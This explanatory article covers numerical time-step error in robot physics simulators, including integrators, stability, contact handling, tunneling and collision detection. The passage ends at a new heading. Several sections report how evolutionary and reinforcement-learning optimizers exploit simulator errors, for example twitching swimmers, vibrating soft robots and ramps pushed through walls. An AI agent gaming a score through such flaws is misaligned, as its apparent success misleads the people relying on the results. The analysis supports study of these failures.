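# Time-step errors in physics simulation and how optimizers exploit them

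## How does a simulator turn continuous motion into time steps?

A physics simulator, or physics engine, is a program that computes how bodies move when forces act on them. Real motion is continuous, but the simulator advances simulated time in steps, usually of a few milliseconds each, and computes nothing between steps. Time-step error is the resulting difference between the computed motion and the motion that the same equations would give in continuous time.

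In a film or a game, this error does little harm as long as the picture looks right. It matters more in robotics, where engineers use simulators to produce controllers. In reinforcement learning, an optimizer runs a controller (the "policy") in simulation, scores the outcome, adjusts the policy and repeats. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) reports that this takes days or years of simulated time, which means billions of calls to the engine. Over that many trials, a policy can come to depend on the engine's errors, and it loses whatever it gained from them when those errors are absent.

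### State, equation of motion, time step

A simulator stores the state of its world: the position and velocity of every movable part. For a robot arm, that means the angle and turning speed of each joint. The equation of motion gives the acceleration that follows from a state and the forces acting in it. For a single body it is Newton's second law, a = F/m. MuJoCo's *Computation* chapter, part of the manual of an engine that robotics researchers use widely, writes the same law for a whole jointed robot as

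M·a + c = τ + Jᵀf

where M is the inertia, c collects gravity and the effects of rotation, τ holds the motor torques and other applied forces, and f holds the contact forces, which the matrix Jᵀ converts into torques at the joints.

This equation describes one instant. To get a whole motion, a simulator has to add up the accelerations over time, and for nearly any robot no formula does that exactly. Witkin and Baraff (1997), in *An Introduction to Physically Based Modeling*, compare the problem to a particle drifting in an ocean current. The simplest numerical method uses the current's velocity at the particle's location to move the particle in a straight line for a short time, called the time step, h, and then repeats. The computed path is therefore a chain of straight segments that approximates the curved true path.

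### Three ways to take a step

Simulators differ in which velocity and acceleration they use to compute each step. For example, a 1 kg mass on a spring of stiffness 100 N/m is pulled 10 cm to one side and released. It vibrates with angular frequency ω = √(k/m) = 10 radians per second, so a full swing lasts 0.63 s. At release, its velocity is zero and its acceleration is −10 m/s². The table shows one deliberately coarse step of h = 0.05 s.

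| Method | New velocity | New position | Result for the spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | v(t+h) = v(t) + h·a(t) | x(t+h) = x(t) + h·v(t) | 10.0 cm, −0.50 m/s |
| Semi-implicit Euler | v(t+h) = v(t) + h·a(t) | x(t+h) = x(t) + h·v(t+h) | 7.5 cm, −0.50 m/s |
| Implicit Euler | v(t+h) = v(t) + h·a(t+h) | x(t+h) = x(t) + h·v(t+h) | 8.0 cm, −0.40 m/s |
| Exact motion | | | 8.8 cm, −0.48 m/s |

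The explicit method moves the mass with its old velocity, which was zero. After the step, the mass has picked up speed while the spring is still fully stretched, so the total energy has grown by a quarter when it should have stayed constant. The semi-implicit method computes the new velocity first and uses that to move the mass. This takes no extra computation, and MuJoCo's manual describes it as strictly better, so the engine does not offer the explicit version. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) reports that most simulation frameworks use the semi-implicit method, often under the name "symplectic Euler".

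Implicit Euler uses the acceleration at the end of the step, which depends on a position that the method has yet to compute. For the spring, simple algebra gives the new position as the old one divided by 1 + h²ω², or 10 cm / 1.25. A robot's forces are too complicated to solve this way, so MuJoCo's implicit methods approximate the forces as linear around the current state and solve the resulting equations once per step. In the simplest variant, this amounts to replacing the inertia M with M + hD, where D measures how strongly the forces resist a change in velocity, so strong damping has the effect of making the body heavier during the step.

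### How the error depends on the step

Witkin and Baraff explain the error of Euler's method with a Taylor series, which expresses the state at the end of a step in terms of the state and its derivatives at the start. Euler's method keeps the first two terms and drops the rest. The largest dropped term is h²/2 times the second derivative. For the position of the mass on the spring, this term gives an estimated error of 12.5 mm, close to the 12.2 mm error of the explicit step in the table.

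Halving h to 0.025 s cuts the error of a single step to 3.1 mm, about a quarter of what it was. But covering the same 0.05 s now takes two steps, after which the explicit method is off by 6.0 mm. The error per step (the local error) shrinks in proportion to h², while the error accumulated over a fixed time shrinks only in proportion to h. A method's order is the power of h in the accumulated error, and all three Euler methods have order one. The fourth-order Runge–Kutta method evaluates the forces four times per step and has order four, so halving h divides its accumulated error by about sixteen. Another remedy, error-controlled integration, varies h to keep an estimate of the error below a tolerance.

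These rates assume smooth forces. When a foot strikes the ground, the force on the foot changes abruptly, and Le Lidec and colleagues note that such dynamics inherently degrade the order of time-stepping methods. A fourth-order method may therefore be much less accurate for a walking robot than its order implies.

### Stiffness and the stability limit

Accuracy worsens gradually as h grows, but stability fails at a threshold. Witkin and Baraff illustrate this with a quantity that should decay to zero at a rate r. Each explicit step multiplies it by 1 − hr. Up to h = 1/r, it shrinks smoothly. Between 1/r and 2/r, it overshoots zero at every step but still shrinks. Beyond 2/r, every overshoot is larger than the last and the simulation blows up.

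For a vibration under semi-implicit Euler the threshold is 2/ω. Eliminating the velocity from the two update rules leaves a relation between three successive positions:

x(t+h) = (2 − h²ω²)·x(t) − x(t−h)

Its solutions stay bounded while the factor in brackets lies between −2 and 2, which means h < 2/ω. (Explicit Euler does worse. Without damping to help it, it makes a vibration grow at any step size, only more slowly at smaller ones.)

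If a much stiffer spring of 1,000,000 N/m replaces the soft one, the frequency rises to 1,000 radians per second and the stability limit falls to 2 ms. At h = 1 ms the vibration stays bounded. At h = 5 ms the factor in brackets is −23. A displacement of a thousandth of a millimeter grows 24-fold in the first step and exceeds six meters after the fifth, 25 ms into the simulation.

Numerical analysts call a system stiff when its fastest motion forces a much smaller step than the motion of interest would need. A stride lasts a good part of a second, so a 5 ms step would trace it well, but one stiff spring anywhere in the model rules that step out, even if the spring hardly moves. The slides for SIGGRAPH's *Physically Based Modeling* (1997) course explain that the largest stiffness in a system limits the step for everything, and that cloth is one of the difficult cases. Motors can cause the problem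 too, because a servo that drives a joint toward a target angle acts like a spring. The *Numerical Methods Primer* for DART, another robotics engine, warns that many control gains that are stable with steps of 1/1000 s are unstable at 1/60 s.

Implicit Euler has no such limit for the spring. It shrinks the vibration at every step, whatever the size of h. This energy loss, called numerical damping, is not part of the modeled physics.

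### Contact

Contact is the hardest part of the loop. Beker and colleagues divide a typical simulator into three routines, which compute how the bodies would move without touching, detect collisions, and calculate the contact forces. Collision detection takes the positions at a sampled instant and returns a signed distance for each pair of nearby bodies, positive for a gap and negative for an overlap. It doesn't check the motion between samples, so it can miss a fast body that passes through a thin wall between one sampled instant and the next.

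An engine could instead compute the exact moment of every impact and end a time step there. These "event-driven" methods can be more accurate, but Le Lidec and colleagues report that most modern robot simulators avoid them because predicting collisions in complex scenes is intractable.

Once the engine has found a contact, it can respond in two ways. Penalty contact treats the overlap as a compressed spring: the deeper the overlap, the harder the push, usually with some damping added. The force follows directly from the current positions and velocities. A constraint solver treats the force as an unknown and looks for a value that keeps the bodies apart at the end of the step. If d is the signed distance at the start, v⁺ the separating velocity at the end and f the contact force, the solver requires that

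d + h·v⁺ ≥ 0, f ≥ 0, and f·(d + h·v⁺) = 0

The bodies must not overlap when the step ends. The contact force can push them apart but not pull them, and it can push only if the bodies are exactly touching at the end of the step.

Suppose a 1 kg block falls toward a floor at 1 m/s and is 2 mm above it when a 5 ms step begins. Penalty contact applies no force until the block overlaps the floor, so the block ends the step 3.2 mm inside it. If the floor is the hard spring from before, it then pushes with about 3,200 N for a full 5 ms, and the block leaves upward at roughly 15 m/s. A spring a hundred times softer raises the stability limit from 2 ms to 20 ms, but the block comes to rest 1 mm deep in the floor instead of 0.01 mm.

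In the first step, the constraint solver slows the block to 0.4 m/s so that it reaches the surface just as the step ends. The solver then stops the block in the next step. Unlike a real floor, the simulated floor starts pushing while the block is still 2 mm away, but the simulation stays stable even with a long step. According to DART's primer, a simple integrator often works for contact because impulses enforce non-penetration, so the integrator never has to handle an extremely stiff force. MuJoCo's manual describes another problem with plain spring contacts. Their force doesn't account for the motor forces and other forces acting at that moment, which introduces an error at each step that later steps have to correct.

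Constraint solvers still leave some overlap because they work with the geometry from the start of the step. Le Lidec and colleagues say that time-stepping cannot avoid penetration without projecting the bodies apart afterwards, which takes a lot of computation. Removing an overlap in one step takes a speed equal to its depth divided by h, and Beker and colleagues warn that this can mean large corrective velocities and jitter. Many engines therefore target only a fraction of the overlap, such as half, at each step.

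How quickly an engine corrects an overlap can decide whether a robot passes a test. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) investigated benchmark episodes in which a robot placed a can correctly in a basket and the can then shot out. They traced the ejections to a collision-detection flaw in NVIDIA's engine, PhysX, which reported an overlap of about 2 cm where the can and the basket wall did not touch. PhysX removes an overlap within the step, up to a speed limit that the user can set, and clearing 21.5 mm in a 4 ms step requires a speed of 5.4 m/s. The researchers then placed the can in the basket at 300 resting poses, without a robot. PhysX with the benchmark's settings threw the can out of place in 91% of them, compared with 5% for MuJoCo with its default settings, which spreads the correction over several steps. The time step did not cause the false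 overlap, but the attempt to clear it within a single step made the response violent.

The two kinds of contact are not strictly separate. MuJoCo uses a constraint solver, but the solver's target is the behavior of a damped spring, so the contacts are soft.

### Three clocks

A learning robot adds a second discrete clock to the simulation. The equations describe a world that changes continuously, and the engine updates its copy of that world once every physics step, h. The robot's policy makes a decision once every control period, T, which usually spans several physics steps.

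*Agentic Robot Creation Through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) is a typical current example. An AI agent set up and trained policies for four small robots in Isaac Lab, a simulation framework for robot learning. For three of the robots, h is 5 ms and T is 20 ms, so the engine takes four steps per decision and the policy acts 50 times a second. At time zero the policy reads the state and outputs a target angle for each joint. The engine advances to 5, 10, 15 and 20 ms with those targets unchanged, and then the policy reads the state again. Keeping the last command constant between decisions is called a zero-order hold. The torques can still change from step to step, because they depend on how far each joint is from its target. For the fourth robot, a gorilla that the team also built as hardware, h is 2 ms and each decision covers ten steps.

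The number of physics steps per policy action varies a lot between projects. The benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues examined use physics steps of 2 or 4 ms, with tens of steps per action.

The physics step h is easy to confuse with the control interval T. A real robot's computer also sends commands at intervals, so holding each command for T = 20 ms can be a correct description of the machine. The 5 ms physics step h exists only in the simulation. Reducing h while keeping T fixed brings the simulation closer to continuous physics under the same held commands, whereas reducing T changes the controller.

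### The choice of integrator

Users decide much of this themselves. MuJoCo's manual describes the time step as perhaps the most important parameter that a user can adjust, and as of late 2026 the engine offers five integrators:

- Euler is the semi-implicit method with an implicit treatment of joint damping, and the manual recommends it mainly for compatibility with older models.
- Implicit extends that treatment to nearly all forces that depend on velocity, including those that arise from rotation, but not to contact forces.
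- Implicitfast leaves out most of the rotational terms to save time, and is the recommended choice for most models.
- Discrete, new in September 2026 and still subject to change, solves for contact and motion in one operation and treats springs implicitly as well, which keeps them stable at steps far beyond 2/ω.
- RK4 is the fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which suits systems that lose little or no energy.

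One of the engine's own example models, a complicated pendulum, quickly diverges under the Euler and implicitfast integrators but conserves energy well under RK4. Two laboratories can therefore load the same robot into the same engine and get different motion because they chose different integrators.

### Why optimization changes the picture

With a sensible step and integrator, the error on a typical motion can be small enough to ignore. But an optimizer picks the motion with the highest score, where the error can be much larger. Suppose a thousand candidate behaviors are equally good in reality, and the simulator's errors shift each score at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The average score is right, but the highest score, which the optimizer selects, is about 3.2 points too high.

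Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call this effect "simulation optimization bias" in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. They prove that the best score found on a sample of simulated worlds is, in expectation, at least as high as the best score truly available, even when the errors in the simulator's parameters are unbiased. The proof concerns randomly drawn properties such as masses and friction coefficients. Time-step error is arguably worse because it is deterministic. The same commands from the same state produce the same error, so repeating a trial does not average it away, and an optimizer that finds a favorable error can go on to enlarge it.

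Some evidence suggests that average accuracy is a poor guide here. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained walking policies inside neural networks that predict a four-legged robot's next state, then tested the policies in a conventional physics model. He fine-tuned 18 copies of a published network. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed, while the original produced one that walked. A neural network's errors do not come from time-stepping, and the study covered only one robot with one gait on flat ground. Still, a user who checks h on a few ordinary motions relies on the same kind of measurement, and those motions may never come near the largest error the optimizer can reach and exploit, which is the error that matters.

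## Which exploits of time-stepping have been documented?

A discretization exploit is a behavior that scores well because of time-step error and loses its advantage without that error. A researcher can confirm one by rerunning the behavior with a smaller time step h, or adding up its energy, and checking whether the gain survives. The published accounts of the best-known cases include no such test. They are anecdotes in which a researcher saw a simulated creature do something absurd, worked out a cause and changed the simulator.

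Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected many of these stories in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for digital evolution, which breeds programs and virtual creatures through mutation and selection, and chose 32 from more than 90 submissions. Karl Sims and Nick Cheney, whose experiments provide the two clearest cases of time-step exploits, are coauthors, so both accounts are first-hand. But the paper gives no energy measurements for either case, and a selection of the best stories can't show how common such exploits are.

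### Sims's swimmers

Sims, a computer graphics researcher, published work in 1994 in which he evolved creatures made of rectangular blocks. His genetic algorithm varied both their bodies and the networks that drove their joints, and bred each generation from the best performers of the last. Lehman and colleagues report that the simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for typical motion but could build up errors when parts moved fast. Some swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them the equivalent of free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

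The collection doesn't explain why the twitching parts were small, but the way Sims modeled water suggests a possible reason. In the simulator he published, each moving surface met a drag force proportional to its area and its speed. Drag slows a block at a rate r that depends on its area divided by its mass, so halving all of a block's dimensions doubles r. Under explicit Euler, each step again multiplies the speed by 1 − hr. With h = 1/30 s and r = 30 per second, the factor is 0 and the block stops in a single step. For a block half that size, the factor is −1, so the block reverses direction at full speed. For a block a quarter of the size, the factor is −3, so it reverses at three times its original speed. Real drag only slows things down, but with this error a creature could get a push from the water by flicking a small enough flap.

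By the time Sims published, he was using an error-controlled fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, usually with one to five steps per 1/30 s frame. The simulator also shortened any step that would have created an overlap deeper than a set tolerance. Sims warned that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that let energy leak into the simulation, and even round-off errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing, though not necessarily practical, way to debug a physics engine.

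This is fairly strong evidence for an anecdote. The person who ran the experiment reported it and identified the integrator as the cause, and the creatures that evolved after the repairs moved without violating physics. It would be stronger if someone had compared the same swimmer under both integrators.

### Explosions in ready-made engines

Later researchers repeated Sims's experiment with physics engines they had not written. Taylor and Massey (2001), in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, used a commercial engine called MathEngine, generally with h = 0.05 s. Under the semi-implicit method, a step that long would put the stability limit at 40 radians per second, or about six swings a second.

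Despite limits on the joint forces, some creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve at the time step used. Numerical errors accumulated until the solver failed to find a solution, and the creatures' body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey aborted any simulation in which the engine issued too many warnings or a creature reached implausibly high velocities. They found similar weaknesses in other engines and thought an evolutionary algorithm would almost inevitably run into them.

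This report is more explicit about the time step than most. The researchers discarded the creatures that exploded, so the explosions were not rewarded exploits. Some of those creatures might have scored well without the checks, because the scoring mostly rewarded distance traveled.

In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami (2006) used the Open Dynamics Engine to evolve creatures that threw blocks. They report no exploits of the engine, but they had restricted every hinge to a single direction of movement to keep the simulation as stable as possible, which may have prevented some exploits.

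### When the body sets the time step

Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how coarsely it could simulate each robot. It treated a body with more cells as less stable and gave it a smaller h. From the account by Lehman and colleagues, the exploit worked like this:

1. Mutations produced robots with only a few cells, and the simulator gave them a large h.
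2. During one of these long steps, the bottom cells moved below the surface of the ground before the simulator detected a collision.
3. The simulator then found the cells in an impossible position and pushed them upward to correct it.
4. The push added energy that the robot had not produced. Repeated pushes made it vibrate and drift swiftly across the ground.
5. The drift counted as locomotion, so selection favored small bodies.

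The simulator's rule was reasonable, because adding cells to a lattice of springs tends to raise its highest vibration frequency, which shortens the longest stable time step. But a stable step can still be too long to simulate contact accurately. A cell can sink ten times as far into the ground during a 10 ms step as during a 1 ms step.

In Cheney's experiment, evolution exploited the rule that chose the time step. The step depended on the number of cells, which was part of the design, so a mutation could make the step longer and the error larger. When h is fixed, a search can only look for motions that the fixed step happens to get wrong. Sims's later simulator also varied h, but in response to estimated errors and actual overlaps, so a smaller body would not have been given a longer step just for being small.

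The researchers increased the damping at contacts with the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and adjusted the calculation of h to reduce how far cells sank. Only the third repair changes the rule for calculating h. The damping removes energy after the error has added it, and the size limit keeps evolution away from the bodies that benefited most. Lehman and colleagues report the repairs together, so it is unclear which was enough to stop the vibration. Their explanation is detailed and plausible, but they don't report the obvious test of running a vibrating robot again with a smaller h and everything else unchanged.

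### Code bugs and unexplained cases

Physics engines have many other faults whose effects can look much like time-step errors on screen. Sims's jumping creatures could shoot into the air by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together. They were exploiting a bug in the collision code, which a smaller step might not have fixed. Another case from the collection is a 1997 aircraft-landing simulation in which enormous braking forces exceeded the largest number the program could store. The program recorded them as zero and awarded a perfect score for a gentle landing.

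An exploit found during development of the video game NERO, released in 2005, is harder to classify. Simulated robots evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up walls. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine but do not say what the bug was. The robots may have climbed by wiggling against the wall so that a contact solver gave them corrective pushes, but that is only a guess.

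*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, describes a similar puzzle from an experiment in which teams of learning agents played hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, which they could do whatever the value of h because the environment let agents apply a force to themselves even when they were not touching the ground. The hiders learned to push ramps into a corner at just the right angle to send them through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. The experimenters attributed this to MuJoCo's contact physics. A long step could have carried a ramp past the wall, or the soft contact could have given way under steady pressure. A smaller h would reliably fix only the first problem.

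Sometimes nobody looks for the cause of an exploit. A typical example is *EC surprising us again*, a laboratory blog post from March 2026 about a student's genetic algorithm for soft robots. The scores rose in a normal curve, but when the supervisor asked for a video, it showed the best robot flying away. The post attributes this to a bug in the physics simulation and gives no further explanation.

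The known cases are also probably a biased sample. People notice something like the flying robot, but if a small energy error makes a walking robot 5% faster, it just looks like a good walking robot, and nobody has a reason to report it.

### Reinforcement learning and AI agents

Rapid vibration recurs in reinforcement learning. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021), every policy trained without a penalty on energy use made the robot tap its feet at high frequency, which would not transfer to a real robot. Such vibration can have causes other than time-stepping. A simulated fish in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) settled on a fast flutter because this was equivalent to a large, slow stroke in the model of the water.

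*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot and a MuJoCo model of it that the researchers built. In early experiments, policies earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly jittering the feet, but the real robot could not reproduce the motion. The researchers then sent high-frequency commands to the simulated motors and adjusted the softness and damping of the contacts until the simulated robot no longer slid along the ground. They also slowed the simulated motors' response, because the stiff joint controllers could produce jerky motion.

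This is better evidence of an exploit than the older anecdotes, because the real robot provided an independent check. The evidence that the time step caused it is weaker. Lupu and colleagues blame imperfect dynamics or contact models, never published the early experiments in full, and don't report running the jittering policies at a smaller h. Changing the contact settings could have removed a flaw in the contact model, a time-step error, or some of each.

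Robots designed by AI agents can also work in simulation and fail in reality. In *RoboBuilder*, Nehme, Nam and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to design small robots that could cross obstacles, and tested the designs in MuJoCo before building them. Fifteen initial designs passed in a simulator based on public data about the parts, but none crossed the real course in 44 attempts. The researchers found ordinary modeling errors. On the real robots, tires slipped, joints pulled apart and gears came out of mesh. One kind of pin could resist only 4.5 N·mm of torque, while the simulator used a value of 24.5, an error that a smaller time step would not have corrected.

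The most careful causal test of a simulator error comes from Zhou and colleagues, who traced cans shooting out of baskets to a flaw in collision detection. They recorded each episode so they could replay it exactly, then changed one setting at a time. Changing only the faulty threshold reduced the number of scripted demonstrations with an ejection from 18 to 1 on the can task. Most of these ejections were not exploits, since they turned a robot's success into a failure. Time-step exploits need the same kind of test, with only the time step h changed.

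*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) reports a time-step error in Acrobot, a standard task in which a controller swings up a two-part pendulum, but its experiment doesn't show a controller exploiting the error. The paper's method searches recorded motion for quantities that should stay constant, such as the energy of a freely swinging pendulum. At Acrobot's standard step of 0.2 s, the error was large enough that the method could not recover the energy, and the researchers had to recompute the motion with finer steps.

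None of these newer studies shows a rewarded behavior losing its reward when the simulation is rerun with smaller h. The case that optimizers exploit time-step error therefore still rests mainly on the accounts of Sims's swimmers and Cheney's soft robots, and on a good understanding of why it should happen.

### Why search finds these errors

An optimizer compares scores, and the score for a swimmer or a walker usually measures distance or speed, not where the energy came from. Movement powered by a time-step error therefore scores as well as the same movement powered by muscle. Dharna and colleagues point out that a person may respect unstated limits out of common sense, but a learning agent faces only the limits that its environment enforces.

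Because the error is repeatable, a creature's offspring can inherit the trick. They can also improve on it, because the error often grows smoothly, so a search can turn a slight, accidental benefit into a large one through small changes. For a part that vibrates with amplitude A and angular frequency ω, the position error of one explicit Euler step of size h is at most about h²ω²A/2, so doubling the frequency can quadruple the error.

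Exploits are also often simpler than the intended behavior. Walking requires several joints to move in the right order at the right time, while twitching requires one joint and a fast oscillator, and oscillators were among the basic components of Sims's creatures. In Cheney's experiment, removing cells was enough. The search has many chances to find something this simple. Taylor and Massey typically bred 300 creatures for 50 to 100 generations, or up to 30,000 evaluations per run.

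*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists the time step with collision geometry, solver tolerance and contact softness as settings that determine which artifacts an optimizer can find. A strategy that appears early may be hard to displace. Taylor and Massey saw this with a legitimate but useless strategy, in which a swimmer pushed once and then coasted to a halt. It beat the mostly random competitors of the first generations, took over the population and often left no easy route to sustained swimming. A time-step exploit can block progress in the same way, because the first clumsy attempts at a legitimate gait have to compete with it.

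## How do bodies pass through obstacles between steps, and what prevents it?

The ramp in the hide-and-seek experiment may have passed through the wall by tunneling, an error in which a body is in front of an obstacle at one time step and behind it at the next. Because the body doesn't overlap the obstacle at either step, collision detection finds no contact and the simulator applies no contact force.

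### When detection is certain

Suppose a ball of width w flies at speed v straight toward a wall of thickness s. The two overlap from the moment the front of the ball reaches the near face until the back of the ball leaves the far face, and in that time the ball travels a distance of s + w. The engine checks positions that lie v·h apart. At least one check is certain to find an overlap only if

v·h ≤ s + w

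At 10 m/s with a time step of h = 4 ms, the ball moves 40 mm per step. If the ball is 20 mm wide and the wall is 10 mm thick, they overlap for 30 mm of travel. The engine checks for overlap only once per step, so it misses the collision for a quarter of all starting positions. It always detects the collision at speeds up to 30 mm / 4 ms = 7.5 m/s. At 20 m/s, it misses the collision for 62.5% of starting positions.

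Whether two bodies pass through each other between steps depends on their closing speed, so two bodies approaching each other at 5 m/s each behave like one body moving at 10 m/s toward a stationary one. Glancing hits are harder to detect because a ball that clips the corner of a box may overlap it for only a millimeter of travel, and no fixed time step catches every such hit.

Parts of a rotating body can move fast even when the body as a whole hardly travels. For example, if a rod 0.5 m long is hinged at one end and turns at 20 radians per second, its tip moves at 10 m/s, or 40 mm per 4 ms step. If the rod is 10 mm wide, it can pass through a 20 mm peg near its tip without the engine detecting a collision. Within 37.5 cm of the hinge, the rod moves slowly enough for the engine to detect the hit.

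Even when the engine detects an overlap, it can push the ball out the wrong side of the wall. If it detects only that two shapes overlap, the natural fix is to separate them by the shortest route, which leads out the far side once the ball's center has passed the middle of the wall. To be sure of stopping the ball on the near side, the engine needs a check in the first half of the overlap, so v·h can be at most (s + w)/2, which halves the safe speed to 3.75 m/s. At 10 m/s, the ball is stopped from 37.5% of starting positions, pushed out behind the wall from another 37.5%, and passes through with no overlap detected from the remaining 25%. A floor that the engine treats as solid all the way down has no far side, so this fault affects shelves, walls and the sides of containers more than the ground.

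### How an optimizer can use this

A robot hand moving at 1 m/s covers 4 mm per step, so the wall in the example would stop it every time. But if an optimizer is rewarded for getting an object to the other side, its odds improve smoothly as the object's speed increases. From a random starting position, the ball gets through 25% of the time at 5 m/s, 62.5% at 10 m/s and 81% at 20 m/s.

The optimizer can then improve the timing. If the ball starts 1 m from the wall, a 1% change in speed shifts its sampled positions near the wall by about 10 mm. At 10 m/s, the range of positions that produce a clean miss is also about 10 mm wide, so a policy that holds its speed to within half a percent could get the ball through the wall on every attempt. Random starting positions would defeat a policy that always throws at the same speed, but not one that observes the distance to the wall and adjusts its speed.

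One countermeasure changes the reward instead of the physics engine. *IndustReal* (2023), a study of robots learning to assemble parts, trained policies to insert pegs into holes and measured the deepest overlap in each episode. The best-performing version discarded any episode with an overlap of more than 1 mm and weighted the others according to depth. The policies learned to avoid overlaps and also learned the task better. This method addresses penetration but not clean tunneling, because a body that passes completely through an obstacle between steps has no overlap at any sampled instant, so its episode would get full weight.

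### Substepping

The simplest way to keep bodies from passing through obstacles is to divide each time step into n shorter ones. The condition becomes v·h/n ≤ s + w, so two substeps are enough to detect the ball at 10 m/s and three to stop it on the near side. DART's primer lists missed collisions among the effects of a large time step and suggests a smaller step for contact problems.

Computation time rises in proportion to n, and thin objects require many substeps. A 1 mm wire that hits a 1 mm sheet at 10 m/s needs a step of 0.2 ms. Any fixed n guarantees that the collision is detected only up to a certain speed. If an optimizer can push the wire past that speed, the wire can pass through the sheet, so the user has to enforce a maximum speed or choose n from the current speed.

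Smaller time steps do not prevent every contact failure. *Intersection-free Rigid Body Dynamics* (Ferguson, Li and colleagues, 2021) tested four popular simulators, mostly with steps between 10 ms and 0.1 ms. In Bullet, a net of chain links drifted and eventually tunneled at large steps. A 1 ms step prevented the tunneling but left small overlaps. In Chrono, a bolt turning in a nut soon cut into the thread and jammed at 10, 1 and 0.1 ms. The same scene made ten times larger ran without overlaps at 10 ms, which suggests that the tolerances depend on the size of objects. MuJoCo handled nearly all the simple scenes but failed on every large one, whatever the step size. The scenes were chosen to compare the engines with the paper's own method, and the engines have changed since 2021.

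### Swept tests

Continuous collision detection examines the path between two sampled positions, usually to find the time of impact, the first moment two bodies touch.

Most detailed shapes are meshes of triangles. Wang, Ferguson and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Benchmark and an Inclusion-Based Algorithm for Continuous Collision Detection*, treat the common case in which every corner of the mesh moves in a straight line during the step. The first contact is then either a corner hitting a triangle or an edge hitting an edge. A corner p lies in the plane of a triangle with corners v₁, v₂ and v₃ when

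[(v₂(t) − v₁(t)) × (v₃(t) − v₁(t))] · (p(t) − v₁(t)) = 0

The cross product gives a vector perpendicular to the triangle, and the whole expression is zero when p lies in the triangle's plane. Each of the three differences changes linearly with time, so this is a cubic equation with up to three isolated solutions. For each solution within the step, the program checks whether p is inside the triangle at that time. If the triangle is at rest and p goes from 30 mm above it to 10 mm below it in a 4 ms step, the solution is t = 3 ms. For two edges, the same equation gives the times when their four endpoints lie in one plane.

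The solutions are generally irrational numbers, which a computer can store only approximately, so rounding makes the program evaluate the position of p at a slightly wrong time. If p crosses near an edge that two triangles share, the error can place it just outside both, and the program misses the collision. Programmers add tolerances to compensate, but Wang and colleagues found that a tolerance has to suit the speeds and sizes in the scene. When p slides within the plane of the triangle, the equation holds at every instant, so it gives no particular time of impact.

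A slower approach from 1992 tests ranges of times and regions of the triangle instead of solving the equation. For each range and region, it computes a box that contains every possible value of the vector from the triangle to p. If the box does not contain zero, no collision can occur in that range. Otherwise the program splits the range and tries again, down to a set tolerance. A careful implementation enlarges the box to cover rounding errors. This makes the test conservative, meaning that it cannot miss a collision but may report one that does not happen.

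Wang and colleagues compared the methods on about 60 million queries from soft-body simulations, using a symbolic algebra program to get the correct answers. Their own method is a faster version of the 1992 approach. The two times are for corner–triangle and edge–edge queries.

| Method | Missed collisions | False collisions | Average time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic equation with rounding | 7,501 | 0 | 7.5 and 0.23 µs |
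| TightCCD, a cautious variant | 0 | 177,915 | 0.24 and 0.23 µs |
| 1992 box method | 0 | 73 | 116 and 216 µs |
| New box method | 0 | 19 | 0.74 and 0.78 µs |

The rounded cubic missed only about one query in 8,000, which many contact solvers can tolerate. That miss rate is a bigger problem with an optimizer, which can return to the one configuration that fails. The new box method removes the misses and is slightly slower in ordinary scenes. On deliberately difficult corner–triangle queries, it averaged about 1,500 µs per query.

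Even with a correct test for whether two triangles collide, an engine can miss a collision if it never runs the test on that pair. To save time, engines first draw a box around the path of each triangle and test only pairs whose boxes overlap. Belgrod, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Time of Impact Dataset for Continuous Collision Detection*, found that the public implementations of six methods lost real collisions at this stage, even with boxes enlarged by 1%. At least two of them stored candidate pairs in a list of fixed length and dropped any further pairs once the list was full. Their own method ran on a graphics card without missing a collision, and on larger scenes it was up to about 20 times as fast as the best existing combination.

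Some simulators use a cheaper repair. They wait until they find an overlap at the end of a step, then estimate the time of impact by dividing the depth of the overlap by the closing speed, and rewind to that moment. This cannot help with a body that has tunneled, since there is no overlap to start from. The estimate is also exact only if the gap closes at a constant rate. Dutta and Dey (2026), in *Exact Collision Gradients for Ellipsoids in Differentiable Simulation*, derive the resulting error in the gradient, which tells an optimizer how the time of impact responds to a small change in the controls. For rounded bodies that move in a plane without spinning, the relative error is approximately

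v·Δ·sin β·tan β / (ρ₁ + ρ₂)

where Δ is the time since the true impact, β is the angle between the motion and a head-on hit, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the radii of curvature at the point of contact. At 10 m/s, 2 ms late and 60° off, with radii that add up to 5 cm, the gradient is wrong by 60%.

Dutta and Dey tested the effect on a simulated pinball flipper that had to hit a ball to a target, using 10 ms steps and 20 different targets. Rewinding with an estimate of the impact time that ignored the flipper's spin misled the optimizer rather than giving it an error to exploit, and the median miss was 7.2 cm. Including the spin reduced the miss to 1.2 mm, and with the exact time of impact the optimizer hit every target almost perfectly.

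### Conservative advancement

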